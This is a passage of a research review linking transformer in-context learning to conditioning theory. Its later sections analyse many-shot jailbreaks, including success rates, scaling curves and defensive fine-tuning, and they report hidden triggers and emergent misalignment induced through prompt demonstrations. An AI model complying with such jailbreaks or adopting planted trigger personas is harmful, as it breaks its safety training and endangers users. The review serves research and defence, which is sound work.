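The discounting view makes no clear prediction here, since none of these examples looks like a mistake.

### Attention with a delta rule

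In attention, every token produces a key, a value and a query, each a list of numbers. The model compares the current token's query with earlier tokens' keys to determine which values to retrieve. Softmax attention keeps all the keys and values, while linear attention combines them into one table of numbers, S, which stays the same size however long the text is.

The simplest update to this table is

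S ← S + kᵀv

It strengthens the connection between a key k and a value v by the same amount each time they occur together, whatever the table already predicts. This is Hebbian learning. A design called DeltaNet uses a different update:

S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

Here kS is the value the table currently returns for the key, so v − kS is the prediction error, and β is the learning rate.

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, showed that DeltaNet's update matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term. The key represents the cues present on a trial, the value represents the outcome, and S holds the associative strengths. The query represents the cue in a later test. If a key combines two cues, kS adds up their predictions, as ΣV does in the Rescorla-Wagner equation. The outcome in DeltaNet is a list of numbers instead of a single number, and the rule applies to each one separately.

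Qiao measured blocking by comparing the response to B with a control condition in which the first phase used an unrelated cue. The blocking index is 1 minus the first response divided by the second. With a learning rate of 0.3 and cues that don't overlap, eight pairings bring A's strength to 0.942 and leave an error of 0.058 when B first appears. After eight trials with both cues, B has a strength of about 0.029, compared with 0.50 in the control condition. The index is therefore

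1 − (1 − 0.3)⁸ = 0.942

The number of trials with both cues doesn't affect the index, because extra trials change the response to B by the same factor in both conditions. Under the Hebbian rule, the response to B grows as much after training with A as after training with the unrelated cue, so the index is zero. Softmax attention also scored zero in Qiao's simulations.

### Blocking in small trained networks

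Qiao chose the keys used in these calculations, but a trained network learns its own keys, which might not keep the cues separate. Qiao therefore trained networks with one or two layers to remember random pairs of cues and outcomes, with 4 to 16 pairs in each prompt, then tested them on conditioning experiments that were not in their training. The networks read lists of numbers instead of words, and most lacked the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers place between attention layers.

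The main measure was a summation test, in which Qiao presented B together with a third cue, G, that the networks had learned to associate with a different outcome. If B was blocked, the output should be close to G's outcome. If it was not, the output should be a mixture of the two outcomes. With four trials in each phase, the blocking score in one-layer networks was 0.259 for DeltaNet, 0.020 for Hebbian attention and 0.006 for softmax attention. In two-layer networks, the scores were 0.253, 0.021 and 0.007, respectively.

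Blocking in DeltaNet also became stronger as the first phase grew from one trial to four. Kamin similarly found that rats showed only partial blocking when their training with the first cue stopped early.

The summation scores and the index of 0.942 are on different scales, but other measurements show that blocking was weaker in the trained networks than in the equations. At the learning rates the DeltaNet networks used, the formula gives an index of 0.96, while the average inside their attention heads was 0.47. Most of the difference arose because the key for A and B together was not the sum of their separate keys. Blocking also weakened when Qiao made the test cues more alike, with the summation score falling from 0.259 to 0.170. Words and sentences often have related meanings, so any blocking in a language model might also be weak.

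The softmax result fits the retrieval view, but it comes from shallow networks trained on a very simple task. The training pairs were unrelated, so learning that one cue can make another redundant would have been of little use. A deeper transformer might learn this from ordinary text. For example, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues uses several attention layers without the softmax, and each layer passes the remaining error to the next.

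Qiao also worked through backward blocking, comparing DeltaNet with exact least squares, which finds the strengths that best fit all the trials at once. A layer design called MesaNet solves the least-squares problem at every step. With a small penalty on large strengths, the least-squares solution is also what a Bayesian reader would expect if it started out thinking each strength was probably near zero.

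After eight trials with A and B together, both methods gave B a strength of 0.50. After eight more with A alone, B's strength was still 0.50 under DeltaNet but only 0.0001 under least squares. Least squares gives the same result whatever the order of the trials, so it shows forward and backward blocking equally. When A's and B's keys overlapped, B's strength under DeltaNet rose in the second phase. These results come from equations and simulations, but they suggest an experiment that could distinguish between two explanations of the inverse frequency effect.

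### Corrections and the return of old responses

Two other conditioning experiments test what happens when a cue stops predicting its outcome (extinction) or starts to predict a different one (re-pairing). The table shows Qiao's results for trained one-layer networks. The extinction test had eight trials in each phase, and the re-pairing test had five.

| Type of attention | Response lost in extinction | Share of the original association left after re-pairing |
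|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 13.9% | 0.065 |
| Hebbian | 0.3% | 0.689 |
| Softmax | 94.2% | 0.676 |

Softmax attention's response fell by far the most during extinction, although it has no built-in error signal. DeltaNet's response fell by 9.3% even when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. A fading response is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a delta rule.

Re-pairing separates the designs much better. DeltaNet almost completely overwrote the old association, while softmax and Hebbian attention kept a mixture of old and new. The language models in Ding's study behaved more like the softmax networks, because they still gave "Thursday" extra probability after the text had corrected the meeting day to Monday. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024) reports a related failure in which models keep giving an answer that worked before, even though the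 situation has changed slightly.

Since softmax attention keeps the original examples, an extinguished response can also come back. Qiao's networks learned an association in one context, went through extinction in a second, and were then shown the cue in the first context again. In softmax networks, the response returned by 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two, beyond any effect of the contexts themselves. Of 21 networks with error-correcting rules, 18 showed no such return. Psychologists call the return of the response renewal. It also occurs in animals, which suggests that extinction doesn't erase what they first learned.

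Renewal could matter for manipulation because a correction made mid-conversation might lose its effect when the conversation returns to the setting where the unwanted behaviour began. Qiao's results make this worth testing in chatbots, but they give no evidence of how often it happens there.

Tests of this kind also need controls. Two-layer DeltaNet networks at first seemed to recover 8.1% of an extinguished response after reading unrelated items. When Qiao kept the tests within the prompt lengths used in training and subtracted the response to a cue the network had never seen, the average recovery was never more than 0.3%. The networks had a general bias towards outcomes that had recently appeared, which could be mistaken for memory of a particular cue. Language models can have similar biases. For example, Tan and colleagues observed a tendency to move away from the latest label.

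### Latent inhibition and Pearce-Hall attention

No published study appears to have tested latent inhibition in a large language model. Qiao's paper and its appendices do not test it, although they describe a design that borrows from the Pearce-Hall theory, one of the main explanations of latent inhibition in animals.

Pearce-Hall attention keeps DeltaNet's update but gives different cues different learning rates. Alongside the table of associations, it stores a running record of the size of recent errors, arranged by the features of the cues that were present. The network can learn to give a higher rate to cues whose features have been involved in large errors. In a simulation where one cue's outcome kept changing and another's stayed constant, Pearce-Hall attention gave the first cue a rate 1.75 times as high as the second's, while DeltaNet gave both the same rate.

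The design had little effect on accuracy. Qiao tested it on a task in which half the cues got a new outcome on every trial and the other half had a fixed outcome with random noise added. With a lot of noise, Pearce-Hall attention scored 0.755 and DeltaNet 0.759, a difference that could easily be chance. When Qiao told the network which cues were which and set the learning rates accordingly, accuracy rose by 0.072, so the task did reward different rates. But noise and real change both produce errors, and the size of an error doesn't show which of them caused it.

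When there was less noise and the record changed more slowly, Pearce-Hall attention did better than DeltaNet in all ten pairs of training runs, but only by 0.0033, about 14% of the improvement available to a network that knew which cues were changing. The learned response to past errors also depended on the task. On ordinary lists where every outcome stayed the same, the networks gave slightly lower rates to cues with larger past errors, which is closer to Mackintosh's theory than to Pearce and Hall's.

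This is a reason not to assume that surprise makes a model learn more. An unexpected example may mean that something has changed, in which case the model should adapt quickly, or that the source is unreliable, in which case it should adapt slowly. Softmax attention, which kept every example, scored 0.805 on the noisier version of the task, higher than all the designs with a fixed-size memory.

Pearce-Hall attention would probably not show latent inhibition, despite its name. When nothing follows a new cue, the error is zero and every entry in the record shrinks by the same proportion. The learning rate depends on a cue's entries relative to the average, so this shrinkage cancels out. The record also starts at zero, whereas in the animal theory a new cue usually starts with high attention. So if the cues' keys don't overlap, the equations give a cue that has appeared ten times without consequence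 the same learning rate as one that has never appeared.

In a language model, the main difficulty would be distinguishing reduced attention to the familiar cue from averaging, in which the model counts each earlier appearance of the cue as evidence that nothing follows. Researchers could present the familiar cue together with another cue that already predicts the outcome. Averaging should weaken the model's prediction of the outcome, while reduced attention should hardly change it.

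### Released models with delta-rule layers

Softmax attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each new token with every earlier one. Some developers therefore combine a few softmax layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory. According to Qiao, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear both include layers with error-correcting updates. Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forgetting factor to DeltaNet, and Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention. MiniMax-01 also mixes two kinds of attention, but its linear layers have no error term.

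Some released language models calculate a prediction error while they read a prompt and use it to change a temporary memory, so part of the error-driven view is true of them by design. The error inside such a layer is the difference between the value a token produces and the value the memory returns for that token's key. This is different from the surprisal of the text, so it doesn't mean that surprising demonstrations change these models' answers more. A rare word could produce a small error if the layer's memory already held something similar, while a common word in a new role could produce a large one.

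Blocking in these layers may also be short-lived. With a forgetting factor, the association between A and the outcome fades a little on every trial, so some error returns and B can become associated with the outcome too. If each trial preserves 90% of the memory, Qiao's index falls from 0.71 after one trial with both cues to 0.16 after sixteen. If each trial preserves 98%, it falls from 0.89 to 0.67. Real models adjust their forgetting to the text, so it's hard to predict how much blocking would remain.

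The softmax layers still have the original tokens, so they could bring back an association that a delta-rule layer had overwritten. Qiao suggests testing whether late corrections replace earlier statements or blend with them, and whether old responses return when their original context does. These tests need only ordinary use of a model, but Qiao did not run them on any full-size hybrid. Qwen3-Next and MiniMax-01 also differ in their training data, so a fair comparison would need models that differ in little besides their attention layers.

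Titans, a design by Behrouz and colleagues, extends this idea with a memory that can be a small neural network, which learns by gradient descent while the model reads. The memory is trained to return the right value for each key, and larger errors generally lead to larger changes. This makes it harder to distinguish training from in-context learning, because the memory network's weights change during reading.

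Titans matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule only when its memory is a simple table and it uses neither forgetting nor momentum. Momentum carries part of each change to the memory over to the following steps. It only superficially resembles the effect in the experiment by Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton, in which an unexpected second shock increased rats' learning on the next trial. Momentum keeps applying the correction for the earlier error, whereas the rats became readier to learn something new. When its memory is a neural network, Titans has no exact equivalent in the conditioning theories that Qiao considered.

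Sun and colleagues found that surprise predicted the spread of a new fact much better when a model was trained on a text than when it was given the text in a prompt. A model with a memory like Titans' might fall between the two. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the answer would depend on how much of the model's behaviour the memory controls.

### The nearest tests in large language models

No study seems to have run Kamin's blocking design on a large language model, although the design would be easy to adapt. For example, a prompt could describe days on which a machine's red light came on before a fault, then days on which red and green lights both came on before a fault. The model would then estimate the chance of a fault after the green light alone. In the control prompt, an unrelated light would replace the red one in the first set of days. A model might show blocking by reasoning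 that the red light was enough to predict the fault, so researchers would also have to reverse the phases to test for backward blocking.

The term "blocking" also has another meaning. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) reports a "blocking advantage" in large language models, meaning that the models learn better when related examples are grouped together, not that one cue prevents learning about another. The paper does show another difference between training and reading. Learning from the prompt worked better with grouped examples, but small networks that learned by changing their weights did better with examples in random order, because grouping made them forget one category while training on the next.

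In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared language models with a Rescorla-Wagner curve more directly. They gave models questions with 20 passages, some relevant and others inappropriate, such as fake news or hate speech. For a Qwen2 model, response quality fell from 74.1 to 61.9 with one inappropriate passage and to 47.8 with nineteen, so the first lowered quality almost as much as the next eighteen together. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to give more weight to information that is rare in the prompt.

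Their equation changes the part of the original rule that predicts blocking, the summed prediction error λ − ΣV. They define V as the probability that the model bases its answer on a given type of passage. These probabilities add up to 1, which is also the value of λ, so the original prediction error would always be zero. To avoid this, they give the other types of passage less than full weight in the sum, which makes the change in V proportional to 1 − V. V then follows a curve that rises quickly and levels off, but many processes that don't involve prediction error produce the same kind of curve.

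The quality measure may also have contributed. Half the score depended on whether inappropriate material appeared in the answer, so a model that summarised all 20 passages could lose a lot from the first bad one and much less from each of the others. Inappropriate and relevant passages also differ in ways other than how common they are. Wang and colleagues describe the link with conditioning as approximate.

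Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, develop the same idea into a general theory. They argue that rare or new material in a prompt causes a large prediction error and therefore attracts more attention. They give examples in which less than 5% of the context had a large effect, for better or worse. But in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the error is in predicting the outcome, not the cue, so a surprising tone produces no error if the shock that follows is fully expected. A rule in which new cues get more attention would be closer to the theories of Mackintosh or of Pearce and Hall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built a full computational model of the process.

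In *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 short conversations to test whether models learn to avoid something after a bad experience. In each one, four turns pair a cue with a consequence, such as a particular software tool with a failure. Two turns on another subject follow. The cue then returns without any reminder, and only the model's first response is scored.

The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, responded appropriately 69.7% of the time. GPT-5 scored 64.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 41.7%, while five doctoral students in computer science all scored 100%. The models did much better when they had to adopt a preference (75.0%) than when they had to suppress a usual behaviour (17.6%). For instance, they learned to favour a certain folder 72% of the time, but to avoid jargon with a confused user only 4% of the time.

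These results bear on how experiences in a prompt affect later behaviour, but they are weak evidence about prediction error. The conversations did not vary how surprising the consequence was, and the conditioning tasks had no matched control without the pairing, so some correct responses may not have come from learning. A model could also recall that a tool had failed and still use it again. The large gap between preference and suppression suggests that a model's prior matters a great deal, since suppression requires the model to act against a strong tendency. An unexpected event may have less effect when the new behaviour it calls for is very unlikely under that prior.

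In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated a pair of unrelated tokens in a prompt until the model could predict the second from the first. They then compared the model's internal activity at the two tokens before and after learning. Six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters learned the pairs with 90% to 100% accuracy, but two of them began to forget after further repetition. Llama 2 7B began to forget after only 40 repetitions.

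Kolling and colleagues found that pairs with moderate initial similarity became less alike, whereas simple Hebbian learning would make them more alike. The changes followed a U-shaped pattern that matches one theory of human memory. The separation was greater when the second token's representation resembled those of many other tokens that could have followed the first. This suggests that learning a pair involves competition with what the model has already learned, and that this can happen in transformers with ordinary attention.

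The U-shape resembles the earlier prediction that moderate surprise should change an old belief most, but the two curves relate different variables. Kolling and colleagues varied how similar the tokens' representations were, which isn't the same as how improbable the second token was after the first. They also measured changes in those representations, which could move further apart without having any more influence on the model's later answers.

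## Whether surprise explains many-shot jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so the first demonstration of compliance in a many-shot jailbreak should be quite surprising to the model. The hundredth should be much less so, because the earlier ones have made compliance more predictable. If an example's influence depends on surprise, each further demonstration should have less effect than the one before. Many-shot jailbreaks do show diminishing returns, but several processes that don't involve surprise would also produce them.

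### Anthropic's measurements

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, reports the best-known measurements, mostly from Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They tested whether demonstrations could make models help with harmful requests, answer questions as a malevolent person would, or insult users who had asked something innocent. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On harmful requests, the success rate was still rising in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 demonstrations were enough to produce malevolent answers in all five models they compared, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

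The researchers also measured the probability of particular harmful responses, which can reveal an effect long before a model actually produces one. The average surprisal of these responses after n demonstrations followed a power law:

average surprisal = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α determines how fast surprisal falls, and K is the level it would approach with endless demonstrations. If K is 0 and α is 0.5, halving the surprisal takes four times as many demonstrations.

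The demonstrations and the final request usually came from the same pool, so the curve also shows how surprising the next demonstration would be. In the example with α = 0.5, by the time surprisal has halved, the next demonstration lowers it by only an eighth as much as before. Influence and surprise fall together, as the error-driven view predicts. But the number of demonstrations rises as surprise falls, so the curve can't show which of them matters. A response can also become more probable because the model has picked up the demonstrations' style, so the curve measures more than willingness to comply.

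Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations. Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaks rely on ordinary in-context learning, which would make the jailbreaks hard to prevent without making models worse at learning from useful examples.

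### Success rates in later models

Many-shot jailbreaks still work on some later models, though less often on the more capable ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested the attack with 32 demonstrations and harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. It succeeded 63.5% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded 36% to 89% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

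In a second test, Chen and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 32 to 256. The success rate rose to 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, but on Llama it peaked at 64 demonstrations. The paper gives Qwen's rate as 39.5% with 32 demonstrations in one place and with 256 in another, so the effect of longer prompts on Qwen is unclear.

Studies of newer models have tested other kinds of jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an automated search that adapted to the models' replies succeeded about 10% to 12% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Cisco found that attacks spread over several turns succeeded 11.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.7% on GPT-5.4, compared with less than 3% for single messages. Earlier turns in a conversation still matter, but neither study isolates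 the effect of adding demonstrations.

### Three predicted curves

Suppose a model initially gives compliance a probability of 0.01, and every demonstration shows compliance. If the model follows a delta rule with a fixed rate of 0.01, each demonstration removes 1% of the remaining error, so the error after n demonstrations is 0.99 × 0.99ⁿ. If it estimates how often this assistant complies, it might start with a Beta(1,99) prior and add one to the compliance count for each demonstration. If it compares two fixed hypotheses, "this assistant is the compliant kind" starts at 0.01, and each demonstration is 1.1 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative.

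| Demonstrations | Delta rule | Estimating a frequency | Probability of the compliant kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 48 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.505 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 0.92 | 0.72 | more than 0.999 |

The curves differ most clearly in log-odds. The first demonstration adds 1 bit for the delta rule and for the reader estimating a frequency, but only 0.14 bits for the reader with two hypotheses. The 101st adds about 0.02 bits for the delta rule and 0.01 for the frequency estimator, but still about 0.14 for the two-hypothesis reader. Diminishing returns in log-odds, which Bigelow and colleagues also had to allow for, are therefore evidence against the simplest two-hypothesis reader. However, a reader weighing hypotheses could reasonably discount later demonstrations that closely resemble earlier ones, because they aren't independent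 evidence.

Bigelow and colleagues also describe an S-shaped curve, in which behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The two-hypothesis reader produces this curve, whereas under the delta rule the first demonstration raises the probability most. But researchers often plot the number of demonstrations on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the beginning and makes the delta rule's curve look S-shaped too. Even on an ordinary scale, a delta rule starts slowly if it acts on a model's scores, as gradient descent does in training. While compliance is improbable, each demonstration raises the log-odds by nearly the same amount, which barely changes the probability at first.

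The curves also differ in how the surprisal of compliance falls once there are many demonstrations. For the reader estimating a frequency, it is roughly 99/n nats after n demonstrations, a power law with α = 1. It falls exponentially for the delta rule and, if the compliant kind of assistant always complies, for the two-hypothesis reader. A clear power law for a single request would therefore be evidence for frequency estimation over the other two, but the published curves average over many requests.

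### Why averages hide the mechanism

An average of exponential curves can be a power law. Suppose a model learns by a delta rule, with a learning rate that differs between requests and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. For a request with rate r, the share of the original error left after n demonstrations is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. The average over all requests is 1/(n + 1), which follows a power law and equals 0.1 after 9 demonstrations and 0.01 after 99. By then, the 5% of requests with the lowest rates account for more than 99% of the remaining error.

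Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that this happens in real data from repeated attempts to get a model to do something. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The negative logarithm of that probability soon falls exponentially as k grows. Yet when earlier researchers averaged this success rate over many mathematics problems or harmful requests, the negative logarithm of the average followed a power law.

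Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law comes from the hardest cases. The average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of single-attempt success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, and, under mild assumptions, only if it is. They checked this with 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request succeeded on it within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no long tail of hard cases, and its average fell faster than a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) adds that on any finite set of requests the apparent power law eventually becomes exponential, when only the hardest request remains.

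These studies concern repeated attempts, whereas a many-shot jailbreak adds demonstrations to one prompt, so only the arithmetic of averaging carries over. Psychologists have met the same problem in human learning curves. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people learning skills. An exponential curve fitted more than 80% of individuals better than a power law did, although averaging favoured the power law. But individual curves needn't be exponential. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found that a series of separate power laws fitted 25,280 individual curves better than a single power law did.

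Retrieval can also produce a power law. Anil and colleagues derived power laws from two mechanisms in a simplified model of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. The shape of the average curve therefore fits at least three of the four views, and researchers would need curves for individual requests to start telling those views apart.

### Bayesian scaling laws and suppressed behaviour

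Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for an ideal Bayesian reader. With two hypotheses, the probability of the demonstrated behaviour after n demonstrations is

p = (P₊^(Kn+1)·ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1)·ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn)·ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn)·ρ₋)

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the hypothesis that the demonstrations support, and P₊ is the probability of the behaviour if that hypothesis is true. ρ₋ and P₋ are the same quantities for the alternative hypothesis. K, which is unrelated to the K in the power law, measures how efficiently the model learns from each demonstration. The predicted probability of the behaviour is a weighted average of P₊ and P₋, and each demonstration multiplies the ratio of P₊'s weight to P₋'s weight by (P₊/P₋)^K.

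Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small transformers that had learned to predict artificial text from five sources. Given only the first 5% of each learning curve, the formula predicted the rest with an average relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163, while three rival formulas had average errors of 0.160 to 0.168. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about equally well.

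The formula is more useful for describing what safety training changes. When the researchers fine-tuned their small models on text from only one of the five sources, modest amounts of training mainly lowered the prior probability of the other four. The models retained what they had learned about text from those four sources, and demonstrations could get them to produce such text again. Larger models needed more training before the prior shifted. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged what the models had learned about the other four sources.

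Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. According to the fitted formula, tuning had lowered the prior of unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations their probability still rose to nearly its maximum. A lower prior delays the behaviour but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, lowering the prior from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of demonstrations needed to make compliance the more likely hypothesis from about 48 to about 72.

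None of this requires surprising demonstrations to have extra influence. Safety training makes unsafe behaviour less likely at the start, so the first demonstrations of it are more surprising. On the error-driven view, each demonstration should then shift the model's behaviour more, partly offsetting the lower starting point. If the model instead weighs two fixed hypotheses, the starting point still falls, but each demonstration adds the same log-odds as before.

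### Training against many-shot jailbreaks

Anil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their power laws. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good responses) made harmful responses less likely without demonstrations, but the exponent didn't fall. They then trained models to respond well to many-shot jailbreaks with up to ten demonstrations. In tests of the supervised version with up to 30 demonstrations, harmful responses without demonstrations again became less likely, but the exponent hardly changed.

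A better starting point can still matter a lot in practice. If K is 0 and α is 0.5, doubling C means an attack needs four times as many demonstrations to reach the same surprisal. In the Bayesian formula, by contrast, a lower prior adds a fixed number of demonstrations. Measuring how many more demonstrations a model withstands after training, at several levels of attack success, would help to distinguish the two formulas.

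Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more encouraging result by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. These included ordinary conversations and many-shot jailbreaks that ended with an appropriate response. On insults, the slope on a logarithmic plot changed from −0.013 to 0.001, so further demonstrations no longer made an insult more likely. With the longest prompts that fitted in the model's context, the tuned model almost never gave an inappropriate response. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

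The disagreement might arise because Ackerman and Panickssery used training prompts with up to 65 demonstrations, while Anil and colleagues used at most ten. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one fairly small model, with up to 48 demonstrations. On one set of harmful requests, the slope remained slightly negative after tuning. By extending the fitted line, they estimated that jailbreaks would start to work on those requests at about 256 demonstrations, which would need a context about four times as long as the one they used.

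On another set of harmful requests, the slope became positive, so more demonstrations made a harmful response less likely. A delta rule can't explain this, because under that rule a demonstration of a behaviour always moves the prediction towards that behaviour. A model that weighs hypotheses could have learned in training that a long run of such demonstrations usually ends in a refusal. The result would also fit the discounting view if the demonstrations became a reason for distrust. In either case, training changed how the demonstrations affected the model's predictions, as well as how probable the behaviour was at the start.

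### Demonstrations the model already expects

A better test of surprise would change how expected the demonstrations are without changing their number. Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments came close to this, because steering a model towards a persona should make demonstrations of that persona less surprising. Under the fixed-rate delta rule above, a demonstration adds 1 bit of log-odds when the behaviour has a probability of 0.01, but only 0.03 bits when the probability is 0.5. The reader estimating a frequency would update by almost the same amounts as the delta rule if steering changed its prior from Beta(1,99) to Beta(50,50).

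The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted adds the effects of steering and demonstrations in log-odds, with no interaction between them. Its accuracy is therefore fairly good evidence against a large role for surprise. A smaller role is harder to exclude, because a delta rule that acts on scores would make the push only about twice as strong at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.5. Steering might also have changed the model's final answer without making the demonstrations less surprising as the model read them.

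In Anil and colleagues' experiments with harmless answers, the model also already expected the demonstrations. After enough supervised fine-tuning on good responses, adding demonstrations of good responses to the prompt no longer made them more likely. The error-driven view easily explains this, since the demonstrations cause little error. But all of the views imply that a model already nearly certain it should respond well has little to learn.

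Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradient descent. They recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on a harmful request as they increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16. The activity moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards that typical of harmless ones. They interpret this shift as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning during the forward pass.

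Their mathematics doesn't show that surprise matters, though. It calculates every demonstration's error using the model's original weights, so later demonstrations never become less surprising. It also averages the demonstrations' effects instead of adding them. If the demonstrations push in similar directions, the equation as written gives roughly the same total effect for 16 as for one, so it doesn't explain why more demonstrations work better.

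### Repetition, length and harmless text

Many-shot prompts are long, and length alone may weaken a model's refusals. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that context length affected the attacks' success more than the number, topic or harmfulness of the examples. They tested several Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of varied harmful examples, harmless examples, a single repeated example, ordinary prose or meaningless text. In several of the Llama models, harmless examples and repeated examples worked at least as well as varied harmful ones.

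Repetition is a particular problem for the error-driven view because, after a few copies of the same example, a model can predict the next one almost perfectly and has little error left to learn from. The hundredth copy shouldn't do much more to convince a reader who weighs evidence, either. Harmless examples and meaningless text are no evidence that an assistant complies with harmful requests. Long contexts therefore seem to weaken refusals in some other way, perhaps because safety training included relatively few long conversations.

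Kim and colleagues' main tests also included an instruction meant to weaken refusals, so the text that filled the context wasn't the only influence on the models. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. As the context grew, attack success usually rose early, fell, and then rose again near the limit, which a single power law can't describe. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as one would expect if the model was learning from them. In the instruction-tuned version, harmless examples worked better.

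Prompt length can't explain all of Anil and colleagues' results. Filling a prompt with meaningless text might stop a model from refusing, but it is unlikely to make the model insult someone who asked an innocent question. The model has to learn this from the demonstrations. Success on harmful requests can therefore combine weaker refusals with a learned habit of complying, and only the learned habit has much to do with the four views.

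The two studies also had different results on variety. In Anil and colleagues' tests, demonstrations on one narrow topic generally did not affect requests on another, whereas varied demonstrations did. Kim and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from mixing topics. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference, since theirs came from public datasets and Anil and colleagues generated new ones. If models had already seen the public examples in training, those examples would have been less surprising, which might have made them less effective. Neither study measured the examples' surprisal, so this explanation remains a guess.

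If varying the demonstrations changes their effect, surprise isn't necessarily the reason. Varied demonstrations are harder to predict from one another, so they cause more prediction error. But they are also better evidence that the assistant complies in general, not just on one topic, which would explain why their effect extends more widely.

Researchers could separate the surprise of demonstrations from their number and length by using a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a question. Half the prompts would begin with a note that the assistant has this habit, which should make the demonstrations much less surprising from the start. The other half would begin with an irrelevant note of the same length. After each note, researchers would measure how much 20 demonstrations of the habit raise the log-odds that the next answer ends with a question, compared with 20 ordinary exchanges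 of equal length. On the error-driven view, the increase should be smaller after the informative note. If the model is weighing two fixed hypotheses, the note should raise the starting log-odds and leave the increase unchanged.

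## Whether surprise explains adversarial demonstrations

An attacker may put adversarial demonstrations in a prompt to make the model answer one kind of question wrongly, or to create a hidden trigger, a word or mark that changes the model's behaviour only when it appears. The most ambitious aim is to change the model's character so that it also gives harmful answers to questions unlike the demonstrations. Surprise could matter for some of these aims and not others.

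### Wrong answers and hidden triggers

Many applications pick demonstrations automatically from a stored collection, so an attacker who can edit the collection can poison it with wrong answers. The experiments with flipped labels showed that such demonstrations can change a model's answers, though often without teaching it the reversed rule. Bigelow and colleagues report that their log-odds equation also works when demonstrations swap the meanings of three sentiment labels. But the equation includes only the number of examples, not how surprising each one is.

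Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, created a hidden trigger without any harmful text. The trigger was a formatting mark, and the demonstrations included individually harmless facts about Adolf Hitler. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler almost every time the next question had the mark, but stayed closer to its usual behaviour without it.

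Both tests used the same demonstrations. A model reads from left to right, so a mark on the final question can't have changed how surprising the earlier text was. Surprisal therefore doesn't explain why the demonstrations affected the marked question but not the unmarked one. Retrieval is a simple explanation, because a marked question resembles the marked examples. The model could also be weighing the evidence and inferring that the speaker changes with the mark, or learning by a delta rule that treats the mark as a cue.

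### Broad misalignment from a few examples

Researchers first saw the broad change of character, which they call emergent misalignment, in fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original finding, in which models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. Early attempts to produce emergent misalignment with examples in a prompt failed, but Afonin and colleagues succeeded in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025). Three leading models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 2% to 17% of the time after 64 narrow examples, and up to 58% after 256.

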